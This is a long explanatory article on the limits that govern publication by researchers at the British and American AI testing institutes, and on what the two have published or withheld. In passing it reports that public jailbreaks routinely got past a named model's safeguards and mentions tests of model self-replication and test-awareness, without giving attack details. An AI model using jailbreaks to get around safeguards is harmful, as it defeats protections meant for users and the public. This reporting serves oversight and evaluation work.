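# Publication limits on AI safety researchers in government, and what they cost a career

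## What can stop a government AI researcher from publishing

The British and American governments each run a small institute that tests advanced AI models, often before their public release. Staff at both look for abilities that could help someone attack a computer network or make a chemical or biological weapon, and the British institute also studies how people might lose control of AI systems. Researchers sometimes publish their findings in papers under their own names. In other cases the institute issues a report under its name, or the findings stay inside government.

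The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

The US institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's standards agency. NIST (2024) traced the institute's origin to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Garance Burke of the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)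 that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Burke put the institute's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

AI developers choose whether to let either institute test a model before release. NIST says the leading developers work with the US institute "on a voluntary basis". When it announced new agreements in May, NIST (2026) noted that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers therefore learn things that a company considers secret, and a company that dislikes how an institute handles those secrets can withhold its next model.

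Publishing matters to these researchers because a paper with their name on it is evidence of skill that a future employer can read and check. UK AISI looks for such evidence when it hires. In its September 2026 *Misuse Red Team* advert, for staff who attack a model's safeguards to find the holes in them, it looked for "peer-reviewed publications in top-tier ML conferences or journals". It expected research scientists to have a strong publication record, while for research engineers it put more weight on building reliable systems. In its June 2026 *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, for a team that studies whether tests of AI models can be trusted, it also accepted blog posts or "other publicly visible contributions". Someone who spends three years on tests that only ministers and developers read would have less to show a hiring panel like that.

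UK AISI does not ask for publications in every job advert. Its *Research Scientist* advert for a chemical and biological post instead asked for a track record of "research or professional experience". Biosecurity employers may already expect part of a good candidate's record not to be public, though one advert is weak evidence for that.

Five kinds of limit can stand between a finding and a published paper, and classification is only one of them.

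| Limit | Who imposes it | What it covers | After the researcher leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | The department responsible for the post | A person's access to secret information | Access ends; duties about secrets already learned continue |
| Classification | Officials with authority to mark information | The information, whoever holds it | Continues until officials lift it |
| Pre-publication review | The employer | Texts that draw on official work | UK: the duty of confidence behind it continues. US: the Commerce Department's rule binds serving employees |
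| Developer confidentiality | The company, by agreement, backed by employment rules or law | What the company disclosed for testing | UK: continues. US: depends largely on the agreement |
| Publication directive | Ministers or political appointees | A body's findings, classified or not | Binds the office; the effect on former staff differs by country |

### Clearance

A clearance is the state's decision that it can trust a person with secret information. British officials call the checks behind it vetting. The department responsible for a post decides what level it needs, and the UK Government's *National security vetting* guidance sets out what each level involves. Every civil servant first passes the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and unspent convictions, which is not formally a clearance. The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds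 a security questionnaire, spent convictions and a search of the Security Service's records. The Security Check (SC) adds credit history and allows regular access to material marked SECRET. Developed Vetting (DV), for frequent access to TOP SECRET material, adds a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees.

The residence requirements matter most to researchers from abroad. UK AISI gives the usual minimum as two years of recent UK residence for CTC and SC clearance, and ten years for DV. But it gave the DV minimum as around five years in its *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations* advert, which closed in March 2026.

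The institute also states that not all roles require vetting, and the level appears from its adverts to depend on the subject of the work. For the red team and the transparency team, it required only the baseline check, had "a strong preference" for people eligible for CTC, and said it would name any higher requirement in the advert. For the risk-modelling team, whose staff work with national security officials, it preferred people eligible for SC and warned that they might have to go through DV. It required DV for the chemical and biological post, and told applicants that this largely restricted the job to UK nationals and that keeping the job depended on keeping the clearance.

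None of these terms is a rule about publishing. A clearance lets somebody read secrets, but a person who has read secret material on a subject has to keep it out of whatever they later write on that subject, and a reviewer has to check that they did. This could come up with every draft for someone working on pathogens, but may never come up for someone studying models that anyone can download.

### Classification and the criminal law

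All information that the British government creates or handles has one of three security classifications, which the UK Government's *Government Security Classifications Policy Quick Read* defines by the harm a leak could do. OFFICIAL covers most public-sector work, where a leak could do no more than moderate damage. SECRET is for information whose compromise could threaten life or seriously damage the country's security or international relations. TOP SECRET is for exceptionally sensitive material that directly supports national security.

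An institute paper on a harmless topic is therefore OFFICIAL information from its first draft. Officials can mark OFFICIAL material "for public release", but not if it is also marked "-SENSITIVE", and they cannot use the release marking on anything SECRET or TOP SECRET. The "-SENSITIVE" marking is for information that is not intended for release and that would interest hostile actors, activists or the media. The damage it is meant to prevent includes damage to an organisation's reputation. This is awkward for researchers, whose work can be marked "-SENSITIVE" because someone has already decided not to publish it.

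Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, whether a disclosure is a crime depends on the subject of the information and the harm in disclosing it, whether or not the information is marked. Most institute staff would come under the provisions for ordinary "Crown servants", a term that includes all civil service employees. They commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about security or intelligence, defence, or international relations without authority. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, and the Act applies equally to former staff. A minister can also serve a written notice on someone whose work is connected with the intelligence services, after which any unauthorised disclosure they make about security or intelligence is an offence, even if it is not damaging.

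Two provisions of the Official Secrets Act 1989 fit AI testing fairly closely. One covers confidential information obtained from another state, which would include results that the US institute shared in confidence. The other covers information whose disclosure leads to a crime or is likely to, and a working method for getting a model to help with a weapon could plausibly fall under it. An approved paper raises none of these problems, because a Crown servant who discloses information in line with official duty has lawful authority to do so.

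In the United States, the main rules on classification are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the expected damage is serious, and Top Secret if it is exceptionally grave. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment, or to classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security. Before seeing classified material, a cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which binds the signer for life unless the government grants a written release. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified has to ask an authorised official before disclosing it.

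How far this applies at the US institute depends on the project. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the institute's job is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of abilities that may threaten national security. The agreements NIST announced in May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, with evaluators from across government taking part. One person could do both classified and unclassified work in the same month.

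### Permission from the employer

Most papers will need clearance before publication, even if they involve nothing secret. Under Britain's Civil Service Management Code, published as UK Government's *CSMC April 2015* (2015), civil servants "must clear in advance" any material for publication that draws on official information or experience. Contact with the media needs a minister's authorisation, unless the department has delegated that power for a block of posts or an area of work. The rule is still current. The code's landing page, UK Government's *Civil Service management code* (2013), was last updated in January 2026 and lists no guidance newer than the November 2016 edition.

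Under the code, civil servants need approval from the head of their department before arranging for a private publisher to issue Crown copyright material. Articles in learned journals and conference proceedings are exempt, but the exemption concerns copyright licensing, so civil servants still have a general duty to clear the text of a journal article first. The code does not specify grounds on which a department must approve or refuse publication, a deadline, or a right of appeal specific to publication.

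American researchers have more protection, at least in the written rules. The Department of Commerce's *Public Communications* (2008), an order that covers all the department's employees, normally treats a scientific paper written on the job as a "Fundamental Research Communication". The author must submit it before publication to the head of the agency or a designee, who may not base the decision on what the research implies for policy, budgets or management. Press officers can help with style and presentation but may not alter the substance. An author whose paper is refused can appeal within 45 days to the agency's senior career official, who should answer in writing within two business days.

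The protection depends on the label. A text that contains proprietary or classified information, or that includes matters of policy, budget or management, becomes an "Official Communication", and the bar on policy-based refusals no longer applies. A paper on a general method for detecting deception in models would keep the label, but a report on how one company's unreleased model performed, with a paragraph on what government ought to do about it, would lose it for containing both proprietary information and policy matters.

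NIST authors also send manuscripts through technical reviewers and an editorial review board before submitting them to a journal. This review is closer to scientific quality control than to secrecy. The Commerce order requires approval from the agency head, who for the US institute is the head of NIST. ABC News reported that the head of NIST was also the institute's acting director in November 2026, so one person could handle two steps that would normally involve two people.

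When a researcher does work in their own time on a topic close to their job, the department has up to 14 days to review the text. The department may check only for restricted material, breaches of ethics rules, and personal opinions presented as its own.

### What developers disclose in confidence

Developer confidentiality applies when a company shows testers an unreleased model, perhaps with its safeguards off, or explains how those safeguards work, and expects them to keep this to themselves. The information need not be a state secret. In Britain, the duty is clearly grounded in the UK Government code, which forbids civil servants from disclosing without authority anything "received in confidence from others", even after they leave. The classification system has a "commercial" marking for such material at every tier, but UK Government guidance requires people to safeguard government information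 even if it is unmarked.

The code also affects a civil servant's next job through its Business Appointment Rules, which apply for one year after leaving, or two years for senior civil servants. The rules aim partly to prevent a firm from gaining an improper advantage by hiring someone who has seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. A tester who joins an AI company after handling unreleased models from three of its competitors comes very close to that case.

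In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Federal law on cooperative research agreements, the usual contract between a government laboratory and a company, also bars disclosure of confidential commercial information that the company supplied, and lets the laboratory keep the results of the joint work confidential for up to five years. It is unclear how much of this applies to AI testing, because NIST refers only to "voluntary agreements" with developers, which may or may not be cooperative research agreements. The type of agreement could determine whether a researcher may publish test scores, even with the company's secrets left out.

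### Orders from political leadership

A publication directive is an instruction from political leaders to release or withhold findings. Issuing one is an ordinary power and requires no secrecy rule. Under the Department of Commerce order, the Office of Public Affairs, which is part of the Secretary's office, decides on the nationwide release of official communications. In Britain, the UK Government code forbids civil servants to frustrate ministers' decisions by disclosing information they had access to through their work. British ministers and their American equivalents can therefore hold back an institute's report.

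In 2026 it became less clear who would give such an order in the United States. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, says the Secretary of Commerce had invited two White House officials to co-manage the US institute around April. It says that in October the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior staff to the White House to report to those two officials. By November the institute had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News.

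### Three cases

The institutes themselves have confirmed only some of these rules. The UK institute has confirmed its vetting terms. It promises recruits "opportunities to publish" but also states that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives". NIST has confirmed that the US institute's work is partly unclassified and partly in classified settings. The rest is inferred from general rules for officials. It is safe to infer that the management code and the Official Secrets Act bind the UK institute's direct employees, who are civil servants, and that the Commerce order binds NIST's. People on secondment or contract may have other terms. The general rules do not establish how either institute handles a particular manuscript or how long that takes.

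Suppose a UK researcher with SC clearance writes a paper on whether freely downloadable models behave differently when they detect a test. The clearance does not prevent publication, because the paper is OFFICIAL. No company has told the researcher anything in confidence, so the paper needs only the department's approval. An American in the same position has signed a lifelong nondisclosure agreement, but it covers classified information and the paper contains none. That paper also needs only to pass review, and the reviewers cannot refuse it on policy grounds.

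A researcher without a clearance may be in a worse position than a cleared colleague. If she holds a developer's results from a test on an unreleased model, she cannot publish them without the company's consent and then her employer's approval, even though nothing she has is classified and nobody has vetted her beyond the baseline check. She still needs the company's consent if she resigns from the UK institute. A job candidate who asks only whether the job requires a clearance would not learn of this limit, which is probably the one that will most often affect anyone whose main work is pre-deployment testing.

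Finally, officials can tell the institute to withhold a report even if it contains no secrets, the developer has agreed to it and reviewers have passed it. In the United States, the researchers can appeal under the Department of Commerce order, but the final appeal goes to the Deputy Secretary, a political appointee, which is little help if the instruction came from that level or above. They might do better to remove the policy content and anything proprietary, then resubmit the technical part as fundamental research, which the department's own rule bars it from refusing on policy grounds. Whistleblower law also protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe is evidence of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy for national security.

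The Commerce order governs employees, so a US researcher who resigned could probably write about the withheld findings, as long as the text contained nothing classified or proprietary. A former UK researcher would still need permission, because the duty of confidence owed to the Crown covers unclassified official information and continues after the job ends.

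## The 2024 joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

In late 2024 the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, then published a long technical report on each. The reports name the models and give most of the methods and scores, so they show how much government testers could publish about a company's product at the time. The US institute has since stopped publishing such reports.

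### Access, timing and drafts

The British had access first. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to testing before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). His government then asked for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the companies refused. Officials dropped the request because they decided that staying on good terms with the companies mattered more than pressing them.

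On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that each memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and that the institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement did not cover who could publish results or whether a company could read a report before publication.

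Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report on it on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and that report followed on 18 December. The institutes wrote that they had "a limited period" of access to each model but did not say how many days. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which predates both reports, gives some idea of the pace. UK AISI planned one to two weeks for a quick automated round, including checks and the write-up, and several weeks for the most thorough tests.

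In the Sonnet report, US AISI and UK AISI stated that they shared their "initial findings" with Anthropic before the model's release, and they made the same statement about OpenAI in the o1 report. Neither institute said whether the companies read drafts or could ask for changes. If Anthropic did have a say, it let through some unflattering findings about its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged the o1 tests in its system card, the safety document it published with the model, but noted that they were "not included in this report", so readers had to get the results from the governments.

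### The tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The two institutes ran separate tests and discussed their methods with each other. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and safeguards. For comparison, the institutes also tested the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three.

Many of the tests treated the model as an agent. The testers' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposed an action. The software carried it out in an isolated virtual environment and sent back the result. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps.

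US AISI tested hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The main measure was Pass@10, the share of challenges solved at least once. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 and the best comparison model solved 14, a difference smaller than the measurement error.

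UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately, which experts had graded by the skill needed. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, meaning one to three years of professional experience, the upgraded Sonnet also led by one challenge, solving five out of 14 against four.

For AI development, US AISI gave the models nine tasks that involved improving a machine-learning program. It scored each result as

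(agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

so that 0% meant no improvement and 100% matched the best human entry. UK AISI used its own mix of software and general reasoning tasks, more than half of them adapted from tasks by the evaluation group METR.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet, November report (best comparison model) | o1, December report (best comparison model) |
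|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges, Pass@10 | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level, Pass@10 | UK | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level, Pass@10 | UK | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning programs, average score | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering, success rate | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
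| General reasoning, success rate | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

In biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge. The upgraded Sonnet did clearly worse than human experts on three sets and about as well as they did at reading data tables. With software tools, it did slightly better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

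Both institutes also tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and that UK AISI found it could routinely get past them too. Both institutes added that this matched earlier research on other companies' models. Even so, the finding was awkward for two governments to publish about a named product four weeks after its launch.

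US AISI also published the full instructions for the automatic grader that scored the jailbroken answers. It disclosed that the grader was a non-public version of Sonnet that did not refuse harmful requests.

### The tests on o1

The December report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. It added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. o1's best result was on US AISI's hacking challenges, where it solved 18 of 40, including three cryptography problems that no other model had solved. On most other tests, it matched or trailed the best comparison model.

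The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their software to compensate, and warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. On one set of UK tasks involving tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. The same trouble may explain o1's lower score.

This time, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI with the hacking tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. So an intelligence agency's involvement did not by itself keep the work secret. The security experts also read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were,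 but the published results do not include those opinions.

The table's two columns can't be used to compare the models fairly, because the institutes changed their methods between the two evaluations. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on the machine-learning tasks in November and 49% in December, after US AISI had doubled the number of attempts and changed the limits on each. Its score on the UK apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%, while the number of challenges fell from 14 to 13. The apprentice-level score for o1 is also not quite certain, because the report's opening summary gives 46%, while its results section and NIST both give 36%.

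### What the institutes left out

UK AISI published names and one-line descriptions for only a few of its private challenges. It said it used private tasks because they can represent specific kinds of misuse and are less likely to appear in a model's training data. The second reason is unrelated to national security. Any tester has a reason to withhold some questions, because a good score means little if the model has already seen the answers.

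The institutes also referred to jailbreaks only by labels such as "Known Attack #1". They did not explain why, but publishing working jailbreaks would have helped people misuse a model that was already on sale.

The largest gap is in biology. In both reports, UK AISI wrote that it "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", and gave no reason. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted the omission on the day the Sonnet report came out. Outsiders cannot tell whether the findings were classified, OpenAI and Anthropic objected, or UK AISI judged them too useful to somebody making a weapon. The biology results that did appear were less sensitive. They came from a public test of general laboratory skills, and US AISI stated that it had not assessed knowledge of biological weapons in the Sonnet tests.

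The o1 report may have no safeguards section simply because the version tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so attacking that version would have been a poor guide to the finished product. The institutes did not give this as their reason.

Both reports carry long disclaimers. The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned that the released models might behave differently. They also declined to judge whether either model was safe or suitable for release. The reports include test results, such as how many hacking challenges o1 solved, but not whether the testers were worried.

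### The unnamed models of May 2024

Six months before the Sonnet report, UK AISI had published results with a different omission, the names of the models it tested. Its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five models already in public use and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers could not tell which models these were, or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

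This update did include biology and chemistry. UK AISI asked the models more than 600 private questions and found that most models did about as well as experts with PhD-level training. The best models solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with 12 meant for university students. Two models completed 20–40% of software and other computer tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and no model completed a longer one. Simple attacks defeated the safeguards of every model that UK AISI attacked. The institute sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model.

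In May 2024 UK AISI published biology results without naming the models, and later that year it published reports that named two models but gave no biology results. It was plausibly avoiding publishing the two together, because that would tell an attacker which model to use. Developer confidentiality could explain the change just as well, since the May models were already public, while the later two reached the institute before release and under agreements with their developers. Anonymity also hurt the science, because no outside researcher could repeat a test on a model identified only as "Purple". UK AISI has since named models in many of its posts, including its September 2026 post on GPT-6 Astra.

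### Who got the credit

Neither joint report names an individual author. The title pages list only the two institutes, and NIST credits "expert engineers, scientists, and subject matter specialists" from their staff. Someone who ran the hacking tests could put the report on a CV, but a hiring panel could not check what that person had contributed without asking one of the applicant's references.

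Researchers could get more visible credit for developing tests than for running them. UK AISI tested Sonnet with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents that it had developed with the company Gray Swan AI. AgentHarm has its own 2024 paper, which the Sonnet report cites with 14 named authors. A researcher who helped build the test could therefore have a published paper under their name, while a colleague who used it on an unreleased model would have contributed only to an unsigned report. In May, UK AISI had announced plans for an outside panel to peer-review its future publications. The joint reports do not mention any such review, and without it they would count for even less in an application for an academic post.

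### Two reports out of how many?

The detail in the reports is quite strong evidence of openness. They total about 80 pages and include scores for individual tasks, accounts of software bugs and admissions that some data were unreliable. UK AISI does not seem to have lost access to models by publishing them, at least not to OpenAI's, which it was still testing in 2026. The two institutes also worked together again that year, on the model Kimi K3.

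The two joint reports are much weaker evidence of how often the institutes published. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, says that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024 but could not release all its results "since they often contain sensitive material". A list of UK AISI's research posts up to early 2025 includes only three that report how particular models performed: the May update and the two joint evaluations. The only pre-deployment tests in those posts are the ones on Sonnet and o1. UK AISI had already carried out "several pre-deployment tests" before either joint report appeared. The Sonnet test may have been one of them, but "several" suggests that there were others.

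TIME identified one of the missing tests in January 2025. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the institute had found no significant new risks. TIME also reported that the institute often kept its results private, citing security and intellectual property.

Both published results were fairly mild. Apart from a few cryptography problems, o1 did about as well as models that people could already use, and Sonnet's lead was mostly small. The reports therefore don't show what the institutes would have done with an alarming result, or with a developer that objected. Developers also gave access voluntarily, a weakness that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had criticised in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. A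 researcher who joined in 2024 could reasonably have hoped to see some of their tests published in detail, but should have expected many others to stay private, even when the testers had found little to hide, as reportedly happened with Gemini Ultra.

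## What the two institutes have published and withheld since 2025

In 2024 the British and American institutes published jointly and in much the same way, but their practices have since diverged. In December 2026 UK AISI was still publishing test results that named OpenAI's newest models, while the US institute had recently published only reports on Chinese models and guidance on how to run tests.

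### What Britain publishes, and in what form

UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is the best guide to where the promised "opportunities to publish" lie. It lists six kinds of risk that the institute studies and gives a fair amount of detail on some of them. It discloses that the institute had built more than 80 automated tests of hacking ability, and it describes 50 tasks that test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It also quotes a prompt the institute uses to see whether models will help with crime, which asks for ways to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. For "dual-use science", meaning scientific skill that could also help someone make a weapon, it has only a footnote saying that it "will not cover details" of the work.

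The agenda also helps explain why UK AISI can count an unpublished result as a success. The institute wants to inform officials and security agencies, shape international standards, and help developers fix their models. Only the work on standards clearly needs a public document.

Some of the institute's researchers publish under their own names, mostly on methods and new benchmarks. Examples include the 2024 AgentHarm paper and the 2025 paper on RepliBench, which tests whether AI models can copy themselves.

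Results on the models themselves more often appear under the institute's name. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems, the latest from October 2025. The institute wrote that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers", and it withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse.

UK AISI's pooled results still included specific findings. The institute has private sets of more than 280 questions each in biology and chemistry. People with PhDs scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set, and the best models did up to 60% better. In another study, non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The institute also compared two models released six months apart and reported that one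 took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, but it did not name either model in its summary.

As in 2024, UK AISI has published worrying biology results without releasing the tasks or saying which model did best.

### Named models in 2026

UK AISI has been much more willing to publish hacking results. In April 2026 it reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations to look for security holes. On 1 December it published a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It found that both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, and put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. It also admitted that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start.

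UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a post from the second half of July, is almost as detailed. It covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. UK AISI found that the best of them, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. It named the open and closed models it compared and gave the cost of running them.

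UK AISI had measured the same gap through most of 2025 and found it was six to ten months, but it described the July post as its first public analysis of the question. A researcher who did that work in early 2025 may have waited more than a year to mention the result in public.

Some British findings reach the public through the developers instead. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, points out that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. This outlet is useful, but each company decides what goes into its document.

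The British institute gives no count of publications by team in its agenda or its Trends Report, so it is hard to say which teams publish most. The 2026 reports on named models were mainly about hacking, so the cyber team has probably published the most results that name a model. It is clearer that the team doing chemical and biological work publishes least, because the institute kept that work out of both the 2024 joint reports and its research agenda, and pooled the findings it did publish.

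Part of the difference may be that people alarmed by a hacking result can do more about it. UK AISI argued in July that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, which they can only do if someone tells them about it. Most readers can't make similar preparations when warned that a certain model is good at virology.

### The United States before June 2026

The US institute published on Chinese models in 2025 and early 2026. On 30 September 2025 the institute, by then called CAISI, released an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, it compared them with OpenAI and Anthropic models on 19 measures, and the American models did better on most. CAISI also reported on security weaknesses and on censorship in DeepSeek's answers. It released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026 (CAISI, 2026). Between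 the two evaluations it worked on guidance for other testers, including a draft released for comment in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

Publishing on these Chinese models was relatively simple because CAISI could download the weights and run the models on its own servers, without receiving confidential information from the developer.

CAISI's work on American models was mostly private. On 5 May 2026, it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In the announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it stated that it had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models. NIST's list of the institute's output, which goes back to late 2024, has only a handful of reports on particular models from before the announcement, so most of the evaluations stayed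 inside government and the companies.

Within a week, the announcement was gone. Courtney Rozen of Reuters found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to her questions. The announcement was still missing from NIST's list in early December. Its removal did not necessarily end the agreements, and two sources told Transformer in July that CAISI was continuing its testing as before.

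### The executive order and the halt

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, on terms that would include nondisclosure. The three agencies had to consult NIST, but the order gave NIST no lead role in testing.

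The order does not mention CAISI or require anyone to stop publishing. It allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had separately told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing results within government. Some officials reportedly thought the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

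CAISI had no agreement it could cite in reply. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not provided for public transparency about testing.

A researcher could wait out the pause more easily than the order. Political leaders can lift the pause at any time, but results from the classified process would still need to be declassified afterward.

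The public also does not know the terms on which developers hand over their models. The administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. Someone considering a job at the US institute that month could not have read the nondisclosure terms that might govern their work.

### The case for secrecy, and the replies

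According to the Journal, the instruction came as officials grew more concerned that people could misuse advanced models, including Mythos, to launch cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, opposes the policy but gives a more specific reason for part of it. If the benchmark is secret, adversaries cannot work out which attacks the government can detect.

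These are good reasons to hide test questions and working attacks, but weaker reasons to hide overall scores, especially for models that anyone can already buy and test. UK AISI faced the same risk from many of the same models, and it kept publishing scores while withholding the details of its more dangerous tasks.

Hickok mainly objects that outsiders cannot check the process. The order does not require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Academics, journalists and smaller AI companies would not know where the threshold was or whether the NSA applied it consistently.

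Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected on more practical grounds. In a letter of 26 June, released by the Office of Senator Budd (2026), he told Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that public findings help other researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He welcomed the NSA's involvement and wanted the agency to work alongside CAISI. He asked only that the administration allow CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible".

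Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August to ask why the White House had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He focused mainly on CAISI's testing of Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. Under the administration's own AI Action Plan, CAISI was to run these tests and publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had dropped the findings from its latest evaluations, and asked whether it would test for propaganda in future. The omission is hard to explain on security grounds, since a list of questions that a Chinese model refuses to answer is of little use to a hacker.

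Khanna also asked about the turnover at the top of CAISI. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting director. The instruction came from the White House while Fall was still director, although a longer-serving director might have got more reports released.

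The institute's move closer to the White House also divided opinion, ABC News reported in November. Critics feared that officials might soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought the move might bring the institute more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute.

### How far the halt reached

The Associated Press reported, in a story that ABC News carried on 8 November, that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, because NIST and its AI institute released at least six documents between the Journal's story and the end of November.

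| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Assessment, with UK AISI, of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI |
| After 14 August | Page on GLM-5.3, also by Z.ai |
| Autumn | Key practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing |
| 9 November | Draft terminology for attacks on AI systems |
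| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful or difficult tasks |

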